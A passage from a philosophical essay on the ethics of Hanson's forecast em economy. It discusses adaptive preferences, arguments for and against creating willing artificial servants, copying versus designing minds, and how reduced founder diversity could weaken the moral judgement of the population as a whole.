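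Other writers warn against dismissing what people in such positions want. *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many adaptive preferences are fully rational, and that the person's own appraisal separates the good ones from the bad. In a survey reported in *Adaptive Preferences*, members of the public were asked about a woman who endures domestic violence, and they tended to see attitudes like hers as rational, free and true to her identity. They may be right about her, but the fact that someone chose the best available option doesn't show that the options were acceptable.

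It would be much easier to tell love of work from resignation in ems than in humans. An employer or regulator could give one copy of a worker a subjective year of paid leisure among friends who don't work, then ask whether it wanted its old life back. For a clan of a million, this would cost about a millionth of the clan's yearly wages. Ems who had only been putting up with their jobs would probably refuse to return. If most of the copies tested went back gladly, that would be much better evidence of a good life than cheerfulness at work.

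### Willing servants

Philosophers have had a similar dispute about artificial people who might be built to enjoy serving. Petersen (2007), in *The ethics of robot servitude*, defends building them. He imagines a robot as intelligent as a person and designed to find clean laundry as rewarding as people find sex. It arrives at your door hoping to do some washing. He compares it to a retriever, which loves to fetch because people bred it to.

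The objection Petersen takes most seriously is that such a life would be unfulfilling. In the philosopher John Stuart Mill's terms, the robot's makers have created a satisfied fool when they could have created a dissatisfied Socrates. Petersen replies that they have added a contented life to the world, not turned a philosopher into a launderer. If adding a life of simple pleasures made the world worse, the birth of every dolphin would make it worse too. He admits that this reasoning leads towards what Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than ten billion people with excellent lives. Petersen has no solution, and he warns that people who stood to gain from willing servants would be tempted to find excuses for making them.

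Competition for hardware weakens Petersen's defence when it is applied to ems. If a city has room for a million more minds and copies of lawyer D outbid everyone else, those copies take the place of other people who could have run on the same computers. Petersen accepts that when the choice is between two possible people, it is reasonable to prefer the one who would have the better life. A supporter of Hanson's world could answer that D's copies earn the money that pays for more hardware, so there will eventually be room for more minds of every kind. But this will happen only if somebody spends the money on minds that don't earn enough to cover their own costs.

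Schwitzgebel objects to willing servants because he thinks they lack self-respect. His main example is Klara, the artificial friend in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, who is clever, happy and entirely devoted to a human girl. He calls her creation an atrocity, though a beautiful and pleasant one, because her makers gave her the intelligence to value herself as an equal but not the emotions to do so. He and Mara Garza had earlier proposed that anyone who builds beings with human moral standing should give them a proper appreciation of their own worth.

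He appeals partly to intuition, asking readers to imagine a being like Klara coming to recognise her own worth while almost everything else stays the same, and to agree that this makes the world better. He also argues that if it is good to respect every other person, it would be odd to leave oneself out. He accepts that classical utilitarians, who count only pleasure and suffering, will probably still disagree.

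Bales argues in *Against Willing Servitude* (2024) that creating willing servants impairs their autonomy, or self-government. A perfect servant's aims all depend on its owner's. It wants to vacuum, for example, because its owner wants a clean room. Its creators also gave it those aims to suit themselves. One reply is that the servant is no worse off, since it would otherwise not exist. Bales answers with the philosopher Gregory Kavka's example of a couple who have a child solely to sell it into slavery. Bales and Kavka both think the couple act wrongly, even if the child would rather be a slave than not exist.

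These objections apply to some ems much more than others. An em who wants whatever her owner wants, as in Caplan's forecast of docile slaves, resembles Klara, but a workaholic who loves drafting contracts and argues with her boss about how to draft them does not. Bales limits his argument to servants who have no desires unrelated to their service. He thinks people could make artificial minds that served humans to some extent without impairing the minds' autonomy, if those minds had a wider range of desires and could revise them.

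Spurs are harder to judge. Schwitzgebel thinks a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save a child is probably admirable, but would be making a mistake if he died to spare a comrade a 5% risk of death. A spur that regards its end as forgetting makes no sacrifice. But if it believes it is dying, and agrees to die so that its employer can save an hour's hardware costs, it seems to value its life too little. Schwitzgebel discusses an extreme case of this from a Douglas Adams novel, in which a talking animal cheerfully offers itself to diners as steak. Competition would favour both kinds of spur, but only the kind that believes it is dying would lack self-respect.

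### Choosing a person and designing one

Most of this literature concerns designed minds, whereas Hanson expects employers to choose among existing people. An example that Bales borrows from the philosopher Alfred Mele helps show why this difference might matter. Ann is an industrious graduate student. Beth is not industrious until the dean hypnotises her and gives her a mind much like Ann's. The two now want the same things, but only Ann seems autonomous.

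Copying a lawyer who already loves her work is like copying Ann, but altering a lawyer until she can think of nothing else, as Alexander expected employers to do, is like making more Beths. Even Petersen considers it clearly wrong to give an existing person new, servile desires that they would have opposed. His defence covers only people who have such desires from the start, so it doesn't cover altering a copy of a lawyer, who already has all the desires of the original.

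Schwitzgebel and Garza also hold that a choice of career, or of self-sacrifice, is fully a person's own only after a long period of exploring different values. A copy of Ann remembers such a period, while a designed servant might have had none. But if the copy is a new person, she herself has never had the chance to explore. She wakes up with a career that somebody else chose, and can't easily afford to try another.

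Pruss (2026) draws on Kant for an argument that might rule out copying as well as design. He holds that making a person to serve our purposes treats that person as a mere means, even if our purpose is for them to live freely. An employer who copies Ann to fill a vacancy has a purpose for the copy. However, Pruss is writing about artefacts, and it is unclear whether a copied human mind is one. He also objects that a designer decides what the new person's basic purposes in life will be. That objection applies much less to an employer who copies Ann without changing her purposes.

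Selecting minds and designing them can produce the same population. Suppose one employer designs a mind that cares about nothing except contracts, and another searches ten billion people, finds someone with the same outlook and makes a million copies. The second employer hasn't tampered with anyone, which answers many of the complaints about how it treated each individual, but the loss of moral variety is just as great. Repeated selection would also blur the distinction, because an employer who repeatedly keeps the most devoted of a thousand slightly different copies is designing a mind by trial and error.

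### Gains and losses

Some of the changes Hanson forecasts would be improvements by almost anyone's standard. Ems would probably be more honest and cooperative than people today, though perhaps only towards their employers and teammates. It is less certain that they would be more peaceful. Even-tempered ems would probably commit few crimes, but they might be readier to go to war if they didn't mind losing copies of themselves.

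Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* suggests that ems might think fast enough to solve problems such as global warming before those problems became unmanageable. It also warns that a few large bombs could kill an entire population concentrated in a few giant cities. These possibilities depend more on ems' speed and location than on their values.

Some losses follow from the forecast itself. Ems would raise very few children, so only copies of parents would remember looking after someone who depended on them completely. People who put leisure first would also become rare if they were somewhat less productive than others.

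Selection for output would make workers more indifferent to people who cannot earn a living only if compassionate people were less productive, and the studies of workers and of the rich give no clear sign that they are. Competition between clans is a greater threat to compassion. A clan that spends 5% of its income on members who can no longer work has less to spend on new hardware, so it will grow more slowly unless the promise of support makes its other members work better. Generous clans could therefore become a smaller share of the population even if every clan's founder were kind.

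The claim that ems would lose their willingness to dissent also assumes that employers would choose obedient people even for complex jobs. Schwitzgebel (2026) argues in *Humanlike* that artificial beings with humanlike moral standing should be both able and inclined to rebel if mistreated. Many of Hanson's ems could meet that standard, but Caplan's would not. Ems would lose love, art or consciousness only if employers altered minds as well as choosing them.

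Somebody has to notice a moral error that everyone shares before it can be corrected, so willingness to speak up is not enough. Conitzer imagines humans who spend their lives on tasks that support ants. When the ants start dying in large numbers for no obvious reason, the humans don't know whether they should respond. They are not especially troubled, and one recalls that "we continued to do our tasks well".

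Hanson's ems would be less narrow than this, because some would be scientists and managers whose jobs involve looking for problems. But employers pay people to find problems that cost money, and moral errors can be profitable. Petersen points out that decent, intelligent people once thought they had good reasons for permitting slavery.

A population with few founders has fewer independent chances to notice such errors. If each person has a 60% chance of judging some moral question correctly, and they make their mistakes independently, a majority vote among three people will be right 65% of the time, among 33 people about 88% of the time, and among 1,001 people almost always. A million copies of one person would mostly make the same mistake, so they would count as little more than one judge. With an effective number of about 34 originals, ems would still judge this question fairly well.

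A bias that all the founders share would do more damage. Suppose devotion to work made people slightly worse at judging how much work anyone should have to do, so that each had only a 45% chance of being right. The majority in a group of 33 would be right about 28% of the time, and the majority in a group of 1,001 less than once in a thousand. Adding clans would make the collective judgement worse, as long as employers chose all of them for the same quality.

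Only people without that bias could correct the error. Biological humans would still exist but would think far too slowly to keep up with em society. Scans of ordinary people could be a better safeguard. Society could keep scans of a few thousand people chosen by lottery, run them from time to time, show them how ems lived and ask what they thought. Few people would enter the lottery while scanning was fatal, so the collection might have to wait until scanning became safe. By then, ems might already hold most of the power, and the safeguard would work only if they wanted the advice.
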